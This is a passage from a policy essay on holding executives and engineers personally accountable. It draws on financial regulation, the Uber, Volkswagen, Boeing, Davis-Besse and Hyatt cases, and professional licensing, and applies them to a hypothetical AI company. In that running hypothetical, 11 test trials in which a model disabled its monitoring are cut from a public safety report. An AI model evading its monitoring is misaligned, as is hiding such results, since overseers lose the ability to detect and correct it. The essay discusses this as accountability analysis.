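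If the firm then breaks a rule, a regulator can act against the manager by proving that the breach happened, that she was responsible for the area where it happened, and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent it. Parliament originally required the manager to prove that she had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began. The regulators can fine her or ban her from the industry. It is also a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision, but apparently no prosecutor has ever brought this charge.

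TSB's failed computer migration is the best illustration of "reasonable steps". In April 2018 the bank, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems to a new platform. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost at once, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the supplier that built the platform. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent, and Abarca had previously run SABIS's Spanish arm.

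Two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests weren't finished, and the confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers were partly predictions and came with caveats. Abarca told the bank that it could rely on the letter. He didn't check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims, the letter never went to the board, and he hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with several smaller launches. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had relied too heavily on the letter, though it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration the year before and had believed throughout that it would not go ahead until everything was ready.

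His fine was £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. The bank had to pay £48.65 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, or about 600 times as much. The case still shows fairly precisely what a careful manager must do. By the same standard, if an external evaluator sent an AI executive a short letter saying that a model looked safe, the executive would have to ask which tests the evaluator had finished and what caveats it had left out.

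Such penalties are rare. The law firm Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. It predicted more fines within two years, but few have followed. In the best-known earlier case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The low number of fines could mean that managers are behaving better or that cases are too hard to prove.

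Official evaluations are favourable, but they rely heavily on what firms and managers say about themselves. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, a large majority of firms said that the regime had improved behaviour. In its *CP18/25* (2025), the regulator described the regime as "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer and noted that several other countries had copied it. In both cases the regulator was assessing its own rules and had no comparable group of banks outside the regime. There is reasonably good evidence that managers now know what they answer for, but nobody has shown that the regime prevented a particular failure.

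HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded that several of the regime's statutory requirements had not brought further improvements in governance or conduct. One requires firms to certify each year that less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do their work. Several respondents to the government's consultation said that the certificate had become a formality. The British government and regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden, and the Treasury also plans to move the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation to the regulators.

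The regulators published more detailed proposals in October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that these would save firms an estimated £230 million a year, and that for some senior jobs firms would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. The Financial Conduct Authority concedes that it would have less information and fewer ways of preventing trouble, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* share that worry. Senior managers would keep their personal duty, so after ten years the government thinks it can drop much of the vetting and certification but still needs the named manager. A country designing a similar rule for AI could start with a handful of executives and leave out the annual certificates for everyone else.

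### Two American security chiefs

The United States has no general equivalent of the British regime, so American authorities have used older laws against technology executives. Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier data breach at the company. He testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data. In October 2016 hackers broke in by much the same route as in the earlier breach and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

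According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan and colleagues tracked the hackers down and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as research. Uber paid them $100,000 under its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but kept the matter from Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

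A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, a former Uber cyber executive, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeals court didn't need to decide that, because Uber did have such a duty, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty himself. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the justices refused to hear his appeal in June 2026, nearly ten years after the data breach.

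The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach from investigators and had to find that he meant to obstruct them. The case didn't make security chiefs liable for being hacked, although many feared it had. The law on obstructing agency proceedings also applied only because the FTC's investigation was already open. If a federal agency were investigating Joan's company and somebody cut the 11 trials to mislead it, that person could face the same charge.

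The case against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, came closer to Joan's situation. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network software, and that thousands of organisations had installed those updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, alleging that a security statement on the company's website described strong passwords and tight control over who could use which systems, while Brown and his colleagues were writing to one another about serious weaknesses in both.

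In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about what the company told investors after it discovered the attack. He let the fraud claims about the website statement proceed against both the company and Brown, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was false and that Brown knew it. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, saying only that it was exercising its discretion, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. But the ruling suggests that an American executive can face a fraud suit over a public safety statement that contradicts the company's internal records, at least if investors relied on it.

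### Who pays the penalty

A personal fine does little if somebody else pays it. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware law, a company may cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and fines in most cases brought by outsiders if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests or at least not harming them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. If she wins, the company must pay her legal costs. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers. The policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment, so the insurance can still cover years of defence and a settlement.

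When a company covers a manager's legal costs or penalties, it is indemnifying her. Without this protection, few sensible people would take a job in which one lawsuit could cost them their house, and innocent managers need lawyers too. But if the company pays the penalty as well as the lawyer, the manager loses little beyond her time and reputation, and shareholders bear a fine intended for her.

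British financial regulators let firms pay for an employee's defence, but firms may not pay a fine that the regulators impose on her or insure her against it. Abarca therefore had to pay his £81,620 fine himself. American law has similar bans in a few areas. A company may not pay the fine of an employee who breaks the federal law against bribing foreign officials. Under another section of Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives and finance chiefs must return certain bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct leads the company to correct its accounts, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that companies can't reimburse them. A determined board might still raise an executive's next bonus to make up for a fine, which would be hard to detect, but it can't spare her a prison sentence or undo a ban from the industry. After the Purdue executives pleaded guilty, the US government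 excluded them from federal health programmes for years, which may have hurt them more than a fine because they worked in the drug business.

### Named roles inside AI companies

Some AI companies have named people to manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of commitments about testing and safeguards. Under the 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together approved decisions to train and release models after reviewing the test results. The officer also received staff reports of possible breaches of the policy and had to tell the board about serious ones. Anthropic gave the job that year to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a group of internal safety experts made recommendations, the company's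 leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process.

These roles resemble those in a bank's statement of responsibilities, but only the company can enforce them. No regulator approves the officer or can fine him for failing to take reasonable steps, and the company can change his duties by revising its policy. A company may give the role to someone with real authority, as Anthropic did. But if lawmakers made the position legally risky without saying who must hold it, a less scrupulous company could give the title to someone with no power to stop a release.

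The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than any American law on this point. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for severe risks across all levels of the organisation. A board committee or similar body should oversee how the company manages these risks. Senior executives, such as the heads of research or product, should be responsible for the risks their work creates. Another senior executive, who may not also run research or product development, should support and monitor the risk work. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, should check that the whole system works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

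Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's suggested signs of this include staff who feel able to challenge decisions and pay that doesn't reward excessive risk-taking. Companies should tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. They should not retaliate against a worker who gives the authorities information about severe risks from the company's models, if she has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The Code's examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and bad performance reviews.

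Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta refused. If a signatory ignores its own allocation of responsibility, the Commission can pursue the company but not the executive. The Code therefore produces something close to the British map of responsibilities, but without the personal duty that makes the map effective.

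### Who would answer for the 11 trials

Under present law, Joan's company might be fined, but probably no individual would have to answer for the failure. If the company had signed the Code and made its head of safety responsible for the accuracy of safety reports, she would lose her job only if the company chose to dismiss her.

If the *Park* rule applied to the report, she could be convicted even though she had never heard of the 11 trials. The chief executive could perhaps be convicted too, since both had the authority to require a check before publication. Saying that somebody cut the line the night before wouldn't help her much, because her duty was to set up a procedure that would catch this. Under a rule like Sarbanes-Oxley's, the executive who signed the report would be guilty only if she knew about the omission.

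The British test gives what seems to me the wrong answer least often, or would if a regulator had the staff to apply it.

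## What happened to engineers prosecuted in other industries

British regulators could fine TSB's Carlos Abarca without proving that he knew the bank's new systems would fail, but prosecutors who charge engineers usually have to prove what the engineers knew. They tried to prove this in cases involving Volkswagen's diesel cars, Boeing's 737 MAX and an Ohio nuclear reactor with a hole in its lid, with very different results. In all three, they accused people of deceiving regulators or customers and charged nobody merely for bad engineering.

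### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, and its engineers realised they couldn't meet tighter pollution limits with a car that people would want to buy. James Liang, one of the engineers, helped develop software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official test, which regulators call a defeat device. The software kept emissions low during the test but relaxed the controls on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Nearly 600,000 cars in America had the software, according to Courthouse News.

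At least some of Liang's superiors knew about the software. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it accepted a statement of facts according to which some engineers had objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. Liang later moved to California and sat in meetings where colleagues assured regulators that the cars complied.

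Oliver Schmidt became involved much later. He had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan and was a senior aide to its head of engine development, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Pleads Guilty in Connection With Conspiracy*. In the summer of 2015, he met California regulators who wanted to know why the cars polluted so much more on the road than in tests, and he hid the reason from them. Another employee soon disobeyed his own superiors and told the regulators about the software.

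Liang pleaded guilty and helped prosecutors, who asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The judge gave him 40 months and a $200,000 fine to send a message to others, according to the news report *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal*. Schmidt also pleaded guilty and received seven years and a $400,000 fine, the most his plea deal allowed. According to Fortune (2017), the judge told Schmidt that he had seen a chance to "climb the corporate ladder at VW". Schmidt had written to the judge that he had followed talking points approved by his managers and a company lawyer.

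German courts convicted more senior employees. In May 2025, after a four-year trial, a court in Braunschweig found four former Volkswagen managers guilty. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received the longest sentence, four and a half years (Bloomberg Law, *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal*, 2025). Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months for aggravated fraud linked to the sale of nearly 3 million cars. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the Volkswagen brand's former board member for development, received a suspended sentence of 15 months (Fortune, 2025). The defendants could still appeal.

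Prosecutors had more difficulty with the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. Volkswagen has confirmed that his weekend post in May 2014 included a memo about the emissions problem, but has no record of whether he read it. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024 and stopped within weeks, after he had an accident at home. Volkswagen has paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to Newswav's *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025).

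### Boeing

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed its nose up too far. Investors who later sued Boeing alleged that the company chose to correct this with software instead of redesigning the aircraft, according to a judge's summary of their complaint in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022). The software, called MCAS, moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the nose wasn't too high.

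Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, dealt with the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted as little as possible. According to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, simulator practice could have cost the company up to $1 million per plane. In March 2016, Boeing's engineers changed MCAS so it could also act at lower speeds. The indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, alleges that Forkner learned of the change that November and kept it from the FAA group. The group deleted MCAS from its final report, and U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it.

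In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS had been operating before both crashes.

A grand jury indicted Forkner in 2021 on six counts. The judge threw out the two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts because software is intangible and so is not a "part" under that law, as AVweb's *Two Charges Against Former Boeing 737 Max Chief Technical Pilot Dismissed* explains. The other four counts were for wire fraud, which required prosecutors to prove a scheme to cheat the airlines out of money.

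The prosecutors' main evidence was a message in which Forkner told a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Unknowingly telling a regulator something false isn't fraud, so they had to show that he then understood the change and deliberately hid it. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about it and that he was a scapegoat. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), by his defence firm Gerger Hennessy Martin, adds that the FAA knew of the change anyway. The Justice Department had partly conceded this in its 2021 settlement with Boeing by acknowledging that other employees had told different FAA staff about the wider role of MCAS (JD Supra, 2021). The jury acquitted Forkner in under two hours.

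Prosecutors charged no other individual over the crashes. The Justice Department had concluded in the settlement that senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct. The SEC fined the former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million in 2022 for misleading investors after the first crash. He settled without admitting the allegations.

The criminal case against Boeing lasted more than five years. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the case if it paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, and the rest went to airlines and victims' families. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, according to the department's *United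 States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the new administration promised not to prosecute if Boeing committed a further $1.1 billion to penalties, compensation and safety.

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, though he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. He called the government's argument that a trial would be risky "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had already signed a confession, The Texas Lawbook reports. The victims' families appealed, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*).

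### Davis-Besse

Nobody died at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, but the case is the closest of the three to Joan's because it concerns a safety report that several people wrote. Judge Gibbons's opinion in *United States v. Siemaszko* (2010) describes how they drafted it. The reactor's lid was six and a half inches thick, and 69 nozzles passed through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks appeared around nozzles at a similar plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked high-risk plants to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or justify waiting. The plants also had to describe their recent inspections and anything that had blocked the view.

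The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until refuelling in April 2002. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the cooling system, drafted the description of past inspections. He had overseen the cleaning of the lid in 2000, when so much hardened acid covered it that the camera couldn't enter five of the 18 inspection holes. His first draft stated that 95% of the nozzles had been inspected. When a colleague, Prasoon Goyal, objected, he changed this to a "majority" and later to 90%, and the contractor who coordinated the answer then deleted the figure. The letter to the NRC still gave the false impression that nothing had seriously obstructed the view.

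The NRC asked for more, so Siemaszko spent weeks preparing a table of every nozzle. According to the accompanying letter, 45 of the 69 nozzles had been viewed in 2000. The prosecution's expert later watched the videos and counted 23, of which only five were clear enough for the examination the NRC wanted. A footnote to the table claimed that the whole lid had been inspected in 1996. Siemaszko's draft had excluded four nozzles from that claim, but a compliance supervisor cut the exception. FirstEnergy's engineers relied on the 1996 inspection to calculate that no crack could yet be dangerous, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. When workers then inspected the lid, they found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick.

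Siemaszko argued at trial that others had changed his drafts and that he hadn't seen the final versions. The appeals court accepted that he had no direct role in one of the letters, but upheld his conviction for it because its author had relied on his table. He had read a nearly final version of the first letter without objecting. To prove that he knew the statements were false, prosecutors relied heavily on what he had told other people. One colleague testified that Siemaszko had worried about the NRC counting the nozzles on the videos "because all the nozzles aren't there". The court sentenced Siemaszko to three years' probation and fined him $4,500.

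Siemaszko presented himself as a whistleblower. After FirstEnergy fired him in 2002, he filed a complaint alleging that it had done so because he raised safety concerns. Part of this claim has real support. In 2000 he had written that the lid should be free of deposits and had placed a hold on restarting the reactor. His manager, David Geisen, lifted the hold, promising that workers would clean the lid first, but they never finished. However, Siemaszko admitted to a federal investigator examining his complaint that he had given the NRC misleading information. He added that the company had seen him as a hero and given him a $1,000 bonus. He seems to have given a proper warning in 2000 and then helped to hide the same problem in 2001.

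Geisen stood trial separately, alongside the coordinating contractor, Rodney Cook. The appeals court's opinion in Geisen's case, attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice* (2010), lists emails in which Goyal warned him about the lid. Geisen testified that he hadn't known the letters were false. The judge told the jury it could convict him if he had deliberately closed his eyes to a high probability that they were false, but not if he had only been careless. The jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three counts, in what the judge called "a close case". The judge sentenced Geisen to three years' probation, including four months confined to his home, and a $7,500 fine.

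Geisen had turned down an offer to avoid prosecution that required him to admit he had knowingly lied. Prosecutors spared four other employees, who testified for them, including Geisen's boss, Steve Moffitt. Geisen had signed the approval sheet for the first letter on Moffitt's behalf. FirstEnergy avoided prosecution by paying $28 million. World Nuclear News' *Siemaszko found guilty in Davis-Besse case* nonetheless blamed one engineer, under a photograph captioned "remained safe - no thanks to Andrew Siemaskzo".

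### The power to ban people from the industry

The NRC can also punish individuals without going to a criminal court. Its deliberate-misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, dates from 1991 and covers licensed companies and their employees and contractors. It forbids employees and contractors from knowingly doing anything that would make the company break NRC rules. It also forbids them from submitting information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC, even if only to their employer. If the NRC shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, it can ban the person from the industry.

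The NRC ordered five-year bans for Siemaszko in 2005 and Geisen in 2006. Geisen challenged his, which had taken effect at once. The NRC's lawyers, Clark, Ghasemian and Sexton (2009), argued in *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* that the jury's verdict should settle the matter. A divided hearing board disagreed. It decided that the NRC's staff hadn't proved that Geisen knew the statements were false, and lifted the ban after he had served more than three and a half years of it. The jury had convicted him under a much stricter standard of proof, which suggests that careful people can read the same emails very differently.

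An equivalent rule for AI would cover whoever deleted Joan's 11 trials, if that person knew the omission mattered and passed the text on to the company as complete. It would apply even if they never dealt with an official. But the NRC can ban people effectively because every nuclear plant needs its licence, and AI companies in California don't need a comparable licence.

### Whether the blame settles in the middle

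Many engineers suspect that prosecutions stop at the people who wrote the emails, because nobody can prove what their superiors knew.

| Case | Convicted | Charged but not convicted | Paid by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Liang and Schmidt in the US; Hadler, Jelden, Neusser and a fourth manager in Braunschweig | Winterkorn, whose German trial broke off | More than €33 billion |
| Boeing | Nobody | Forkner, acquitted | $2.5 billion under the 2021 settlement; a further $1.1 billion committed in 2025 |
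| Davis-Besse | Siemaszko and Geisen | Cook, acquitted | $28 million to avoid prosecution |

The Davis-Besse case fits this suspicion fairly well. Nobody above Geisen stood trial, although Moffitt testified that the shutdown date had been an "issue of great discussion" at the plant. The Boeing case partly fits it, since prosecutors charged only a technical pilot. But they lost despite having his messages, because people elsewhere in the company knew more about the software than he did.

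The Volkswagen emissions case is the best evidence that prosecutions can reach senior managers. The Braunschweig court gave its heaviest sentence to the man who had run diesel development, and in 2023 a Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. Stadler admitted that he had accepted the possibility that cars were rigged and let sales continue. German law can treat accepting a risk in this way as intent, so the court didn't need proof that he was certain. Two men, Liang and Schmidt, went to prison in the United States, partly because American police could arrest them. Liang lived in California, and Schmidt had come to Florida on holiday.

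Emails can also help prosecutors build cases against senior people. Goyal's emailed warnings helped to convict Geisen, the manager who received them, because he couldn't easily claim that nobody had told him. Senior people are safest when they hear bad news only in conversation or, like Winterkorn, can say that they never read the memo.

Broader data support a weaker version of the claim. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 American agreements from 2001 to 2014 that let companies avoid or postpone prosecution. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, and most of the 414 people they charged were middle managers or similar. But Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues traced 2,206 people whom American authorities had identified as responsible for false company accounts between 1978 and 2006. Of these, 93% lost their jobs and 28% faced criminal charges and penalties.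 The study doesn't measure how many guilty executives the authorities never identified.

### Deterrence

The judge who sentenced Liang wanted to deter other engineers, but there is little direct evidence that such sentences work. In 2016 Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime and found that punishment alone had no consistent effect. Regular inspections combined with advice to companies seemed to reduce offending, as did using several measures together. Few of the studies could separate the effect of prosecuting individuals from that of punishing their employers.

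In a 1996 experiment, Raymond Paternoster and Simpson gave about a hundred people, mostly business students, invented situations in which a manager could commit an offence, such as breaking pollution limits, and varied the risks and rewards. People who thought the act seriously wrong mostly said they would not do it, whatever the penalty. Those with weaker moral objections were less willing when they expected punishment or disgrace. This suggests that personal penalties can deter the people most likely to offend, but refusing in a questionnaire is easier than defying a manager when a deadline is close.

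Prosecuting Volkswagen's engineers did not end emissions fraud in the car industry. Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2025 to a long-running fraud in which its engineers falsified emissions data, and they had continued after Liang and Schmidt went to prison. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and Volkswagen's engineers had cheated for nearly a decade before they were caught.

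### What an AI regulator would have to ask

Prosecutors could convict Siemaszko because the NRC had asked specifically what the plant had inspected and what had blocked the view, and its rules required a complete and accurate answer. Somebody had to mislead a federal agency in writing to keep the reactor running. SB 53 requires only a summary, so a manager at Joan's company could leave out the 11 trials without telling an outright lie.

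A regulator could ask how many times the company tested whether the model would disable its monitoring, how many times the model did so, and which results the public report omits. Anyone hiding the 11 trials would then have to give a false number. A state regulator would need its own criminal offence, because the federal false-statement law protects only federal agencies. Legislators would have to word the offence to cover software, or a defendant might get the charge dismissed, as Forkner did with the first two counts.

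Forkner's acquittal also suggests that an AI company's staff could pass false statements to regulators in good faith if they never see the raw test results. Approval sheets like those used at Davis-Besse could partly solve this. Siemaszko initialled the sheet for the letter containing his table, and his initials helped to convict him, although he claimed to have signed before the text was final. An AI company could have one named person sign for each test result and another sign for the finished report after checking it against the results.

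None of this would help if Joan's company reported all 11 trials accurately and released the model anyway. Prosecutors charged no one for cleaning the reactor lid badly or for letting MCAS depend on one sensor, and a jury would struggle to say when such a decision becomes a crime. Licensing boards can judge these decisions more easily, as Missouri's board did after two hotel walkways collapsed in Kansas City in 1981.

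## Professional licences, codes of ethics and duties to refuse or report

A licence is official permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. In the United States, each state has a board that licenses engineers. A candidate usually needs an accredited degree and about four years of supervised experience, and must pass two examinations, one in general engineering and one in her own branch. She can then call herself a professional engineer, offer her services to the public and seal plans. She uses the seal, a personal stamp, to certify that she prepared the plans or supervised their preparation and takes responsibility for them. Cities generally won't approve plans for a large building without a seal.

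In return for a licence, an engineer owes duties to people who never hired her. Engineering codes require her to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public, which means putting it ahead of what her client or employer wants. If she breaks the rules, the Missouri Revised Statutes allow the state's licensing board to censure her, put her on probation for up to five years, suspend her licence for up to three, or revoke it. The board may also refuse to license anyone whose licence another state has revoked.

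### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into its crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six long steel rods ran down from the roof through both walkways and supported each one separately. The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

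Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, found that the change roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The connections failed under at most 31% of the load that the city's building code required them to bear. The original design would also have violated the code, with about 60% of the required strength, but it would have held the people on the walkways that evening.

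Daniel Duncan ran the structural work at the engineering firm G.C.E., and Jack Gillum, its president, put his seal on the drawings. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), Duncan had not done the necessary calculations when he assured an architect that the new arrangement was safe. When a technician at G.C.E. asked about it, Duncan said it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He and Gillum then approved Havens's detailed drawings without properly reviewing the connection.

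They had another chance to catch the mistake when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that it had found the walkways satisfactory.

The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such connections. The court replied that custom can't override Missouri's statute, which makes the engineer responsible. An engineer who sealed any document for a project was responsible for the whole project unless he attached a signed disclaimer, and Gillum hadn't attached one. He had also sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld its decision, but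 neither man was convicted of a crime.

The board had much less to prove than a prosecutor would. It relied on gross negligence, which the state's hearing commission defined as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty", and the commission could infer that indifference from the men's actions. The court held that the men were open to discipline once their design went into the building with their approval, whether or not it ever fell. In practice, though, the collapse prompted the case. The board filed its complaint two and a half years later, the hearing took 27 days, and the appeals court ruled in 1988.

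Suppose a licensed engineer had to seal the safety report at Joan's company. Under a rule like Missouri's, the engineer would be responsible for the whole report, including sentences that lawyers rewrote after she had read them. She could lose her licence for sealing it without checking it against the test record, even if nobody could prove that she knew about the 11 missing trials.

### Why software engineers rarely need a licence

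Havens's engineers faced no such discipline. Missouri exempts full-time employees of manufacturers from licensing when their engineering relates to the employer's products, and the court thought this probably covered a steel fabricator's staff. Most states have a version of this "industrial exemption". The usual justification is that the company is responsible for its products, whereas someone who hires an engineer to design a house depends on that engineer. As a result, most American engineers have no licence, including many who design cars and aircraft. A state that wanted to license engineers at AI companies would probably have to narrow the exemption first.

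Texas started offering software engineers a licence in 1998, and at first applicants could qualify on experience alone. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018) notes that the Texas board closed that route in 2006, so applicants had to sit an exam in another branch of engineering until a software exam was introduced in 2013. The first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total. Only 19 people registered for April 2018, and NCEES, the council that sets the exams for state boards, held the last sitting a year later. In one year, according to NCEES, 16 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 1,608 for electrical power.

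IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineering society IEEE, partly blamed the general examination that candidates had to pass first, because many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. But software engineers could also do almost everything without a licence that they could do with one.

Canada regulates engineering more broadly. The provinces and territories allow only members of self-governing associations to practise engineering or call themselves engineers, and this restriction generally applies even to those who work only on their employer's products. Ontario's law covers design, evaluation, advice and reporting that require engineering principles and concern the protection of life, health, property or the public welfare. Its industrial exemption applies to the machinery a company uses to make its products, but not to the products themselves.

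Ontario's definition, read literally, might cover Joan's tests, but Canadian associations have struggled to apply their rules to software. In 2023 an Alberta court refused to stop the software company Jobber from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers", and the province then changed its law to let people use that title without a licence.

Ontario's misconduct rules may be a better model for AI than its rules on professional titles. An engineer commits misconduct if she neither corrects nor reports a situation that she believes may endanger the public. If someone without technical authority overrules her on work she is responsible for, she must clearly explain the likely consequences to her employer. At an AI company, this second duty would at least stop an executive from later claiming that the safety team seemed to have no objections.

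### What the computing societies can do

Computing has professional societies, but they can't stop anyone from working. The code of ethics of the largest, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), requires members to report any signs of risks that might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", though members should check the facts carefully first. They must keep confidential information secret unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code, and even then they may give it only to appropriate authorities.

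AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, has adapted this code for its own field. Under its version, members who can't reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess it frequently or not deploy it, which is demanding for anyone who works on frontier models. A member's own ethical judgement should also be "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept work. Under the much shorter IEEE code, members agree to hold public safety paramount and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".

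On paper, these codes deal with Joan's case better than SB 53 does. An ACM member in her position would have to report the missing trials, and a colleague who deliberately cut them to mislead readers would have broken the rule on honesty. But ACM's harshest penalty for the colleague would be expulsion, and its lighter sanctions include a letter of admonishment and temporary bans from conferences. Someone normally has to complain within 180 days, and if the case reaches ACM's full council, three-quarters of its members must agree on any penalty.

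ACM disciplined or expelled some members under its previous code of ethics, but this "didn't happen a lot", according to Don Gotterbarn, who led the work on the 2018 code (Xconomy, *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018).

The bylaws of IEEE (2022) similarly provide for censure, suspension and expulsion. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced the five-year suspension of a senior member, but he had broken the part of the code about how members treat other people. An expelled member can keep their job. Many AI engineers have never joined either society, so the codes don't bind them.

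### Permission to report, a duty to report and a right to refuse

Under the ACM code, members should report risks and use their own judgement about what work to accept, but the code can't make employers tolerate either. Laws in other occupations do more to protect workers who report risks or refuse work.

A right to report leaves the choice to the worker. American privacy law normally stops a nurse from sharing patients' records, but it lets her give them to a health regulator if she believes in good faith that her hospital is endangering patients. It doesn't punish her if she doesn't report the danger.

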